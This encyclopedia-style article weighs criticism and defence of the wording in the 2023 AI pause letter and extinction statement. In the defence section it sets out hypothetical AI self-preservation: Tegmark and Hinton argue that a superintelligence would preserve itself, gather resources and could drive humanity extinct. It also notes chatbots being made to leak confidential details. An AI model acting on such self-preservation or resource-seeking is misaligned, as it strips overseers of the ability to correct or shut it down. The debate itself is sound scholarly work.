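# Criticism of anthropomorphic, agent-centred language in open letters on AI risk

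## The disputed wording and where it appeared

In 2023, two short public documents introduced a very wide audience to the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger all of humanity. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest systems for six months (the pause letter). In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a single sentence on the risk of human extinction (the extinction statement). Well-known scientists signed both. Other researchers objected, and much of their criticism was about the language.

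Most of the criticism concerns one phrase in an open letter. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asks whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Critics object that this describes a commercial product as if it had a will of its own, while defenders consider it a fair description of where the technology is going. The wording could affect policy, because a reader who pictures a rival species may want different laws from one who pictures a careless company.

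Large language models prompted this debate. Engineers train these programs on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies offer them to the public as chatbots and assistants. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released a new model, GPT-4, shortly before the pause letter appeared.

### The two documents

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023. Its main request is that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories will not. According to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else who signed first saw the letter when the Institute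 asked them to sign it, so a signature is weak evidence that the signatory would have chosen the words "nonhuman minds".

The public saw the letter about a week after the date on it. Somebody shared the text on social media before the Future of Life Institute meant to release it, and pranksters added false names to the list of signers. More than 1,100 people had signed by the night of 28 March, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Mathews (2023), in a Fortune report titled *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, put publication on 29 March and the number of signers above 1,200. A copy that the Institute made on 5 May shows 27,565 signatures, and its website now shows 31,810. Both later totals come from the Institute, which vouched only for the signers at the top of the list after the false names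 appeared.

Critics disputed the phrases "powerful digital minds", "nonhuman minds" and "loss of control of our civilization" in the letter, and "extinction from AI" in the extinction statement.

That statement is much shorter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, gives its single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that day. The Center kept the text short because, according to its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, experts found it hard to voice their worries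 about the most severe risks, and a succinct sentence might make it easier.

### Anthropomorphism and agent-centred language

Critics usually criticize these phrases as anthropomorphic, meaning that they attribute human characteristics to something that is not human. A driver who complains that the car "doesn't want to start" is anthropomorphizing it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) lists mental states, emotions, intentions, motivations, agency and social capacities among the characteristics that people project in this way.

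Agent-centred language presents the AI system as the actor where the writer could have named a person or a company. For example, "AI replaces us" might describe the same events as "Employers replace their staff with software", but only the second sentence names someone who could have decided otherwise.

Researchers tend to classify agent-centred wording as anthropomorphism. When editing articles about AI for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues counted a description as anthropomorphic if its verb was strongly associated with human activity, as "crafting" content is, or if it presented the AI as the agent of the action rather than as a tool someone uses. "AI is producing content" therefore counts because it makes the AI the agent, even though "producing" is less strongly associated with human activity than "crafting". *From "AI" to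 Probabilistic Automation* (2024), an earlier study of how people describe such systems, similarly has one category for agency and separate ones for wording that presents a machine as thinking (it "knows" or "believes") or communicating (it "tells" the user things).

The pause letter's phrase "nonhuman minds" attributes mental capacities to AI systems while explicitly denying that they are human-like. The word "nonhuman" therefore counts against the accusation that the writers took a language model for a sort of person. The word "minds" fits what Freire and colleagues call mind perception, the broader habit of attributing mental capacities to things. They divide those capacities into agency (planning, self-control, communication) and experience (feeling, pain, consciousness). Crediting a system with agency does not mean crediting it with experience, so the phrase does not imply that these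 minds feel anything.

The verbs after "nonhuman" are still agent-centred, because the minds do the outsmarting and replacing, whatever sort of minds they are. Deleting "nonhuman" would make the sentence more anthropomorphic, but the minds would still be its actors.

A sentence is not anthropomorphic merely because an AI system is its grammatical subject. English often uses inanimate things as subjects without implying intention, as in "the river flooded the town". Freire and colleagues think that a verb such as "says", in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", can encourage a reader to see an intentional speaker, but they stop short of calling grammar a proper cause of anthropomorphism. Hou and colleagues similarly instructed the program that coded their participants' writing to skip phrases like "the model predicts the next token", where the system is only the grammatical subject,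 and to flag a phrase only if it implied a human-like capacity or independent agency.

### The letter, verb by verb

The table covers the "digital minds" sentence, the four questions that begin "Should we", and the sentence after them. Where a verb has no subject directly before it, as with "to develop", the table lists the subject implied by the earlier part of the sentence.

| Passage | Verb | Subject | Who or what acts |
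|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital minds" sentence | develop, deploy | AI labs | companies |
| | understand, predict, control | no one, "not even their creators" | people, who cannot do it |
| Question on propaganda | let | we | people |
| | flood | machines | AI systems |
| Question on jobs | automate away | we | people |
| Question on minds | develop | we | people |
| | outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, replace | nonhuman minds | AI systems |
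| Question on civilization | risk | we | people |
| Sentence after the questions | delegate (in the passive) | such decisions | nobody named; "unelected tech leaders" would receive them |

The four questions contain nine verbs. "We" is the subject of four, and machines or minds are the subject of the other five. The writers did not leave people out, since every question opens with a human choice and all the listed verbs in the "digital minds" sentence have human subjects. But in the clauses that describe the harm, machines are the subject of "flood" and minds are the subject of "replace".

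The writers could also name people as the agents, as they did in the question on jobs, where they asked whether "we" should automate all the jobs away rather than whether machines should take them. The letter describes machines flooding information channels with propaganda, but the sentence about misuse in the Institute's FAQs describes "malicious actors" using the systems to do bad things.

Some of the machine verbs are also milder individually than they sound together. "Outnumber" requires only a headcount, as when sheep outnumber people in New Zealand. New products routinely obsolete and replace old ones. Of the four verbs, only "outsmart" needs a subject with some kind of intelligence. A reader could take "replace" in the sense that cars replaced horses, which happened because people bought cars, but the letter's clause mentions no one in the buyers' role. With "minds" as the subject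 and "us" as the object, the four verbs in sequence do read like a rival's campaign.

The meaning of "we" is less clear than the table suggests. In "we call on all AI labs", it can only mean the signers. In "Should we develop nonhuman minds", it has to mean humanity, or at least society, yet hardly anybody in that group could develop such a mind. The Institute acknowledged as much when it explained that its call addressed "a very small pool of actors" with the capability. "We" therefore refers to people without singling out OpenAI or Google. The "digital minds" sentence comes closer to identifying the developers, since it mentions "AI labs", but it describes them as "locked in an out-of-control race", which is not quite the same as saying they chose to race.

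"Loss of control of our civilization" uses a noun, "loss", instead of a verb. "Our" indicates whose civilization it is, but the phrase doesn't specify who would control it afterwards. Its position straight after the question about minds suggests that the machines would. Mark Alfano, however, wrote in a comment under the Daily Nous post that the danger was a loss of control to the ultra-wealthy, including some of the letter's own signers.

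After its four questions, the letter says "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a sentence that quotations of the letter tend to omit. It doesn't specify who would do the delegating, and the next sentence, on when "powerful AI systems should be developed", doesn't specify who would develop them. Still, the writers come closest here to identifying the people who might decide whether the minds get built, and they object to leaving the choice to them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quoted all four questions in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* but stopped just before this sentence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), reviewing 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, introduce the letter with its phrases on minds and civilization and also leave out the tech leaders. Their remark that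 existential-risk positions discuss AI as "a potentially autonomous agent" fits the phrases they chose better than it fits the sentence about tech leaders.

The rest of the letter consists mostly of demands on laboratories, developers and governments, which are the grammatical subjects in those passages. Near the end, however, AI is the subject when the writers mention the economic and political disruptions "that AI will cause".

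The extinction statement is a weaker example of agent-centred language than the pause letter. Its subject is "mitigating the risk", with no one named to do the mitigating, and AI is not the subject of any verb. "From" marks a cause, as in "death from cold", and a cause need not be an actor. The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war do not settle whether the statement treats AI as an actor, since pandemics spread without intent and nuclear war is something governments do. "Extinction from AI" could cover both a system that escapes its makers' control and people who use a system to kill. A critic can still complain that the statement's one sentence mentions no one, including the companies that build AI.

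### The objections and the defence

Critics have raised three objections to this wording. The first, made by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, is that it exploits the killer robots of science fiction and draws attention away from the harm that AI already does. They also accused the letter's writers of "criti-hype", criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' exaggerated claims. The third objection builds on the view of Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. According to this objection, describing the machine as the one that acts hides the people who should be held responsible. Defenders reply that words like "outsmart" describe the competence that many AI companies are trying to build, and don't imply that the result will be human or conscious.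 They draw on the Future of Life Institute's point that many of these companies openly aim to match the best humans at almost any task.

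## The critics' case against the wording

Critics often combined their objections to the two documents, but the objections rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others. One objection is that a phrase like "nonhuman minds" evokes science fiction. Another is that the phrase is hype because it does not describe anything companies are building. The third is that the sentence containing the phrase leaves out the people responsible, an objection that could hold even if the phrase were accurate.

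### Science-fiction imagery

Narayanan and Kapoor published their post on AI Snake Oil the same week as the pause letter. They wrote that science fiction has "primed us to think of terminators and killer robots".

The critics' argument is roughly that the wording evokes a familiar story from fiction, in which an artificial creature turns on its makers. They argue that minds that "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" fit this story so well that readers fill in the rest from memory. Because attention, research money and politicians' time are limited, they say, whatever goes to the imagined danger is lost to harms that are already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor make this last point most bluntly, saying that such worries have "sucked up the oxygen".

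They built their post around the letter's own questions, and set against each one a harm that they considered real.

| The letter's question | The harm they call speculative | The harm they call real |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Malicious groups spread machine-written falsehoods | People rely on tools that make mistakes |
| Jobs | Language models make all jobs obsolete | Companies use artists' work without paying and gain power over workers |
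| Minds and control of civilization | Long-term existential risk | Attackers exploit chatbots and the assistants built on them |

They could point to cases of the harms in the right-hand column. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. Users had already found ways to make nearly every released chatbot leak confidential details, which a badly secured product can do without having a mind.

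The critics' better argument is about the associations an audience brings to the words. An argument that relied only on the idea's origins in fiction would be poor, because novelists can anticipate real dangers, as H. G. Wells did when he wrote about atomic bombs decades before physicists built one. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 encyclopedia article by the linguist Emily Bender, traces the idea of thinking machines through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", and Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s. Bender argues that when technologists speak in earnest of thinking machines, they take advantage of their listeners' familiarity with those fictional worlds.

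The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks the same stories influence the people who build AI systems. In an interview with UnHerd, he described colleagues who grew up on the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films and on Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He said they want to build what they saw on screen, but also feel a duty to warn everyone that most of those stories went badly for humans. This would explain why the heads of AI companies signed a statement about extinction and carried on building, which puzzles many outsiders.

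Press coverage of the letter provides a small example of the priming that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that some of the letter's backers believed researchers were about to create dangerous, sentient systems like those in *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. The letter never mentions sentience. The reporter may have learned of the belief from the backers themselves, but a reader who had those films in mind could easily get the same idea from the phrase "digital minds".

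The weakest step is the claim that attention to the distant danger came at the expense of attention to present ones, which critics supported with anecdotes rather than measurements. The most concrete anecdote, from an article in The Conversation, is that Canada's innovation minister responded to the pause letter on Twitter, while two other open letters on AI, one from artists and one from civil liberties organisations, did not receive the same attention. The contrast is real, but a letter signed by Elon Musk might have drawn more attention than the other two whatever its wording. According to the same article, long-term fears were also being used to rush Canada's AI bill through without enough consultation. If so, those fears sped up legislation that also covered present harms, which is a different fault from distracting people from it.

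Evidence that others repeated the phrases is easier to find. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the Center for AI Safety's statement about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, less than four months after its release.

### Criti-hype and overstated capability

The word "criti-hype" comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. According to Vice, Vinsel set out the idea in the essay *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". A company announces that its product can do something astonishing, and a critic, instead of checking the claim, warns how terrible it will be when the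 product does it. Readers then hear from somebody who seems independent of the company that the claim is true, which gives the company free advertising.

Criti-hype can occur without fear of extinction. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, found it among campaigners against present-day uses of AI, such as software marketed as able to read emotions from faces. Many psychologists doubt that faces reliably show what people feel. Campaigners who ask only that such software treat all races equally concede the seller's main claim, that it works. Sharma wants campaigners to ask first whether a system works at all, and treats their criti-hype as one of the obstacles to regulating systems that cannot work.

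Narayanan and Kapoor applied the charge to one citation in the pause letter, which lists OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 among its sources for the claim that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". That paper had drawn attention for the model's scores on human exams, including the American bar exam for lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that tests designed for people are poor measures of how useful a language model is in practice. A bar exam is useful for assessing people because those who can answer its questions usually have the other skills a lawyer needs, but nobody could assume the same of a program. On their reading, the letter accused OpenAI of recklessness while repeating its marketing claims, and helped to portray the company as a maker of "otherworldly tools".

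Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, widened the complaint in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and to OpenAI's reports that the model could solve problems absent from its training data. Outsiders could not test OpenAI's claim because the company would not describe the data. Bender and Hanna argue that people who warn of doom then cite these papers, treating unverifiable company research as evidence of danger.

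This form of the objection holds up best because it applies even if GPT-4 was strong. It requires only that the letter's writers took a company's word for the model's strength when that company profited from being believed.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the wording leads to policy designed for the wrong kind of object. The letter compares AI with technologies that governments have held back before, such as human cloning, and they thought this treated AI like nuclear weapons. Containment suits a dangerous mind or a bomb, but a compressed version of a Meta language model already ran on an ordinary laptop in March 2023, and the knowledge of how to build such models had spread widely. They therefore thought that exaggerated fear would do little to contain AI and would give companies an excuse to hide their models from researchers who look for flaws. OpenAI had already cited the risk of misuse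 when it withheld details of GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to regulate AI applications as products, under safety and consumer-protection law.

#### The researchers whom the letter cited

The charge of hype carried extra weight because the letter cited some of the people making it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts objected after finding their work in the letter's footnotes. Three of them, Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper whose title likens language models to parrots that repeat likely sequences of words without understanding them.

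Mitchell, then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and so set priorities that suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. She also found it unclear what would count as "more powerful" than GPT-4, a phrase central to the letter's main demand. Gebru objected to the letter citing their paper for the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. She wrote on Twitter, as NDTV reported, that the paper warns against such inflated claims: "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper."

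Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Reuters in reply that to cite a source is to claim its support for one sentence, not for the whole letter. This is a fair rule about citations, but it doesn't answer Gebru's complaint, which was about the sentence containing the citation.

Bender answered in a Twitter thread, calling the letter a "hot mess" that was "just dripping with AI hype". Bender agreed that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race but objected to the phrase "digital mind", denying, as Popular Science reported, that anyone had built one or was on the way to building one. Bender argued that the risks had always come from the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of old patterns of oppression, and damage to the natural world and the supply of reliable information, not from AI being too powerful.

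Bender argues that so many experts see a mind where there is none because of how people read. Readers work out what the writer must have been trying to convey, rather than extracting a meaning contained in the words. This requires imagining a writer, and readers do it by reflex even when a program has produced the text. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who used it, asked him to leave the room so that he would not see the conversation. Bender thinks that modern chatbots are far more complex but affect their users in the same way. Philosophers dispute whether "mind" must mean more than fluent and competent performance.

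The claim about capability is also the part of the critics' case most vulnerable to advances in AI. Bender and Hanna wrote that language models have no understanding of text and no ability to reason. Many researchers disputed this about GPT-4, and it is much harder to defend about the systems of 2026. Bender still made the claim in an encyclopedia article finished in January of that year.

#### Words with two meanings

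In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) offer an account of how overstated terms stay in use after people object to them. Many AI terms, including "agent", have a narrow technical sense and a richer everyday one. "Hallucination" technically means that a model has produced something false, but in ordinary speech it means that somebody has seen what isn't there. A speaker can let the audience hear the richer sense and, when someone objects, fall back on the narrow one. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting". They think a speaker can do it without intending to deceive, since the effect on a mixed audience is foreseeable and institutions reward it regardless of intent.

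One of their examples is a well-known paper on "chain of thought", the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Its title states that the technique "elicits reasoning", although the text leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

LaCroix and colleagues discuss the vocabulary of the whole field, not open letters, and their account only partly fits the pause letter. It doesn't fit "minds" well, because "mind" has no agreed technical definition for a writer to fall back on. It does fit the reply that "outsmart" claims only competence, which offers a modest meaning after the sentence has made a less modest impression. But the writers wrote "nonhuman minds" from the start, so they had narrowed the phrase at least a little before anyone complained.

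### The people left out of the sentence

In Scientific American, Bender and Hanna mainly criticized the extinction statement, and their own account of the danger focuses instead on what people and companies do. Employers lay people off from stable jobs, then hire them back at lower pay to correct the software's output. Companies train AI on the work of artists and authors without paying for it. Studio executives try to buy permanent rights to AI copies of actors for a day's pay. The phrase "replace us" in the pause letter might cover several of these events, but it leaves out the people who arranged them.

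The two descriptions suggest different remedies. If employers rather than machines are replacing workers, legislators can use existing labour and copyright law instead of trying to restrain the machines. Bender and Hanna suspect that the companies understand this well. They point to the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments about "the most significant sources of AI risks". Bender and Hanna call those promises toothless, and think they hinted at apocalypse in a way that spared the executives from discussing their products' existing faults.

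Bender's encyclopedia article explains what causes an accountability shift, in which blame moves from people to a system. A person refused a benefit by an official knows who is answerable. If the agency uses software to decide, people are still responsible, but it is harder to trace which ones. Bender takes four causes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: many people contribute to the system, software makers disclaim liability in their licences, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the computer is the easiest thing to blame. Bender argues that anthropomorphism makes the problem worse by suggesting that the system could replace human judgement and perhaps even answer for its decisions.

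Bender gives the example of Diella, a chatbot. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that it would become a cabinet minister and take decisions on public tenders, with the aim of preventing corruption. Awarding a contract usually calls for judgement, and Bender argues that elected officials were shirking the judgement they owe the public. The anthropomorphic title came with a transfer of authority, but Rama's government made that transfer itself, and it is difficult to say how much the title contributed. Experiments can test whether such wording changes whom people blame.

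The Center for AI Safety, which wrote the phrase "extinction from AI", later helped draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, that complicates the argument. According to Bareis and colleagues, the bill would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on large AI companies, but the governor vetoed it. They object to its alarmist framing, but it is hard to see the bill as a way of excusing companies, and it suggests that the people who chose the agentless sentence knew whom to hold responsible.

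The critics sometimes use the grammar they object to. Bender and Hanna write in Scientific American that "algorithmic management programs" subject workers to wage theft, and Narayanan and Kapoor write on AI Snake Oil that "AI tools" will shift power away from workers. Both sentences arguably make the software the actor by the test that Hou and colleagues used. But Bender and Hanna name employers a few paragraphs later, and Narayanan and Kapoor name companies in the same sentence. That suggests judging a text by whether it identifies the responsible people somewhere, rather than by a single clause. The pause letter partly meets that standard.

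#### Lanier's tool and creature

Lanier published "There Is No A.I." in the New Yorker on 20 April 2023, according to Lanier's own list of writings. A pioneer of virtual reality who has worked at Microsoft since 2006, Lanier had declined to sign the pause letter. Lanier told UnHerd that the letter "still mystified the technology" by treating it as a new alien entity. Lanier describes a language model as a giant mash-up of things people have written and drawn, and so as a form of collaboration between those people. On this view, a programmer can explain a chatbot's strange outburst by tracing it to the soap opera or fan fiction it imitates. If people treat the model as an alien, Lanier says, nobody knows which regulation would help or how to define harm.

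Lanier draws a comparison with the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner that crashed twice and killed hundreds of people. A flight-correction program played a part in both crashes, but Lanier blames how Boeing sold the aircraft, withheld information about the program and trained pilots to use it. He argues that treating an AI system "as a creature instead of a tool" invites the same kind of disaster, because people will release it to the public without the instructions and controls they would demand for a machine.

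Unlike most of the critics, Lanier doesn't claim to have refuted the other view. He told UnHerd that belief in anyone else's inner experience is a matter of faith, and that the collaborative picture is "equally valid, but actionable". His case therefore depends on the practical claim that people who picture an alien mind can't decide what to do about it. The pause letter is some evidence against this claim, because it describes nonhuman minds and still lists demands, including shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit.

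Lanier (2014) made the argument long before ChatGPT, in *The Myth Of AI*, a response to warnings about AI from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The main example was automatic translation, which seems to be the work of a clever machine but depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who are not paid for them. Lanier wrote that "we have to ignore the contributions from all the people" behind such a service to keep up the illusion that it is a freestanding artificial creature. More recently, Lanier has compared language models to Wikipedia, with the reservation, as TechCentral.ie reports it, that the contributors are less visible and far less willing.

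Lanier differs from Bender and Hanna over which people left out of the wording matter most. Translators and artists are owed something, while executives and employers should answer for what they did. Bender and Hanna write about both groups, but Lanier's remedy, which is to credit and pay contributors, mostly helps the first. Describing AI as "made of us" could even obscure the second group's responsibility, since it attributes the technology to everyone who ever posted online, much as the letter's "we" shares out responsibility for the decision to build it. It may be relevant that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Lanier that he mostly agreed with the essay.

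### A review of the academic literature

These critics were all responding to particular texts. Bareis and colleagues reviewed scholarly writing on AI and existential risk to see whether it used the same kind of language, and their study is the most systematic evidence supporting the critics.

A search of two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024 found 233 records that mention AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". Removing duplicates left 188, and reading the abstracts cut these to 110 papers that seemed to be mainly about the subject. At least two of three reviewers then read each paper against a common coding sheet, and they dropped another 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81.

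The reviewers conclude that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI prevail in this literature. Many papers define AI by comparing it with people and present the two as rivals. A "considerable proportion" tie the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar inner states, usually without explaining how a machine would develop them. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Almost none of the 81 papers discuss what such a system would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. The reviewers found only one paper that directly addresses the power and strategic interests of the large technology companies. The rest present AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow.

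The second finding supports the complaint about hidden responsibility better than the first supports the complaint about anthropomorphism. Bareis and colleagues count comparisons with human performance as anthropomorphic. One of their examples is a paper that defines dangerous AI as superior to humans at planning, persuasion and hacking. That definition is about competence, and defenders of the pause letter would say that it attributes nothing human to the machine. The reviewers also use words like "many" and "considerable" instead of counts to report how common each habit is, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 81 papers describe a conscious machine and how many describe only a very capable one.

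Bareis and colleagues sampled peer-reviewed papers and no open letters, so their sample cannot show that the Future of Life Institute's writers shared the assumptions of the paper on machine mortality. Much of the argument about AI risk took place in books, essays and blog posts, as noted in an earlier review they cite, and the sample leaves these out too. They acknowledge that critics seem to publish outside the two databases. The search terms probably also reduced the coverage of corporate power, because a scholar who studies the power of technology companies has little reason to write a paper mainly about extinction.

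### Rejecting the risk or only the wording

Some critics deny that AI could be catastrophic, though defenders sometimes answer as if all of them did. In Scientific American, Bender and Hanna call the potential to wipe out humanity "imagined" and the rogue machine a "fantasy". They object to the wording because, in their view, it describes nothing real. Bareis and colleagues come close to this position. They see some use in speculation, but they class the scenarios as "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems that it would be nice to have, and do not think policymakers should prioritise them. The article in The Conversation makes a slightly weaker claim, that humanity's fate "might not be on the line".

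Narayanan and Kapoor hold a middle position. They "recognize the need to think about the long-term impact of AI", and they agree with the letter that misinformation, jobs and safety are three of the main risks. But they reject the letter's version of each, along with what they call "fever dreams" about machines with general human-level intelligence. Narayanan later developed this position, but even in March 2023 the dispute was more about emphasis and evidence than about whether to think about the future at all.

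Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, the fourth of the cited researchers who objected, accepts that AI can contribute to existential threats but disagrees about how. She had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", she told Reuters, adding that other serious risks do not get "Hollywood-level attention". On this view, the extinction statement would need little change, but the nonhuman minds would be irrelevant.

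Of these critics, Lanier goes furthest in accepting the danger while rejecting the language used to describe it. "I'm not anti-doomist", he told UnHerd, and he thinks people could use the new technology to destroy themselves. But he expects them to do it by believing too much in their software's intelligence and giving up their own judgement. In his view, a letter warning the public about alien minds therefore adds to the danger.

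## The signers' defence of the wording

Many critics took "nonhuman minds" as a claim about what AI systems are like on the inside. The Future of Life Institute says it is worried about what the systems will be able to do. On this reading, "outsmart" describes a result, as when a chess program beats a grandmaster, and implies nothing about what the system feels or wants.

### Competence without malice

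The central claim of the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for general readers, is that "the real worry isn't malevolence, but competence". The Institute argues that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, would be very good at achieving its goals, whatever they were, and that people could suffer if those goals conflicted with their own. Similarly, engineers who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam have nothing against ants. The argument doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious, since a driverless car does a pedestrian the same damage whether or not it feels anything.

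The Future of Life Institute evidently wrote this before the pause letter, because it says in the same text that the best policy is to speed up safety research and not to impede the technology. LaCroix and colleagues describe speakers who fall back on a modest meaning after somebody objects to a bold one, but here the modest meaning came first. The Institute used "outsmart" in that modest sense when it wrote that nobody has created anything able to outsmart us "wittingly or unwittingly", since a machine can outsmart people unwittingly only if outsmarting requires no awareness. On its current page about AI, the Institute makes a comparison with chess, where a program beats human players without relying on any particular move, so a person can be sure of losing to it without knowing how.

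The Institute also shares the critics' dislike of killer-robot imagery. It complains about journalists who illustrate articles with red-eyed metal robots, and it says that a typical headline about the rise of robots describes the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. The pause letter includes none of these qualifications, though, so readers new to the Institute had no way of knowing which sense of "outsmart" its staff had in mind.

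A month after the letter, Tegmark (2023) published a much fuller defence in TIME, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. The title refers to a film in which people ignore a comet heading for Earth.

1. Many companies are trying to build AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research. Such a system could design better systems, which might soon lead to superintelligence.
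2. A superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would do better at it by preserving itself and gathering resources.
3. A more intelligent party with different goals can destroy a less intelligent one without hating it.
4. A superintelligence whose goals differ from ours could therefore drive humanity extinct without being evil or conscious.

The example for the third step is the West African black rhino. People drove it extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and had other uses for the animals' habitat and horns, not because they hated them. Tegmark thinks human extinction would most likely happen the same way, as a "banal side effect" that the victims could not predict.

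Tegmark answers the objection that machines cannot have goals with the example of a heat-seeking missile. A person being chased by one would not be reassured to hear that AI can't be conscious and can't have goals. The Future of Life Institute's introduction gives a longer version of the argument, in which a machine has goals "in the narrow sense" if its behaviour is goal-oriented. The simplest explanation of the missile's path is that it has a goal of hitting its target, and a goal in this sense is enough to worry the person it is chasing.

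The comparison with a heat-seeking missile is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the danger depends on feelings, but it defends only part of the letter's wording. It can support "outsmart" and "replace", but not "minds", because nobody calls a missile a mind. Tegmark seems to have been unsure about the noun. Near the start of the essay, he puts it in quotation marks when he writes that we may soon share the planet with more intelligent "minds", but he later refers to "alien digital minds" with no quotation marks around the phrase. A missile also has an owner, and who fired it matters to a legislator, even if its target has no time to care.

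The rhino comparison also leaves out that engineers build AI systems and try to choose their goals, whereas rhinos did not build the people who killed them. The comparison therefore applies only if the engineers' attempts fail. Tegmark makes a similar point, writing that safety researchers have so far failed to develop a trustworthy plan for aligning a superintelligence with human interests or controlling it.

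Other researchers dispute the second step, about self-preservation, the most. Geoffrey Hinton defended it in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell whose work the pause letter cited), told the magazine that intelligence doesn't work like this, since a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources to make sure that nothing can stop them.

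Mitchell's example shows less than it seems to, because fetching coffee is not an open-ended goal and people who fetch it have other goals that restrain them, such as keeping their friends. Safety researchers are more or less trying to give AI systems restraints of that kind. But the example does show that much of the argument depends on the phrase "almost any open-ended goal", and Tegmark gives no reason to expect that AI systems will have such goals. Mitchell also grants the Institute's main point, saying that if people give these systems access to things like bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

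Tegmark is more relaxed about science fiction than the Institute is. He quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s and remarked that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". This answers the weak version of the critics' objection, that an idea is suspect because novelists had it first. It leaves open whether the letter's phrasing leads readers to imagine the wrong things.

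### The reply to the charge of hype

In FAQs published on 31 March 2023, within days of the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute addressed whether the letter just fuelled AI hype. It answered that current systems were already competitive with humans at a wide variety of tasks. It added that many leading scientists thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to compete with the best humans at almost any task, was achievable, and that no law of nature prevented it. The Institute therefore worked on the assumption that AGI was possible and would arrive sooner than many people had expected.

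The Institute then admitted, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," but added that if they were right, the implications for society would be profound. This is an argument for precaution. A government could act on the letter without being certain of AGI, just as a town can build a flood wall without being certain of a flood. The admission also separates the Institute from the companies whose marketing it supposedly repeated, since a company selling a product has little reason to suggest that the product may never exist.

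The Institute did not address Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific complaint that the letter relied on OpenAI's own paper for its claim about present abilities. The FAQs repeat the phrase "human-competitive" without new evidence.

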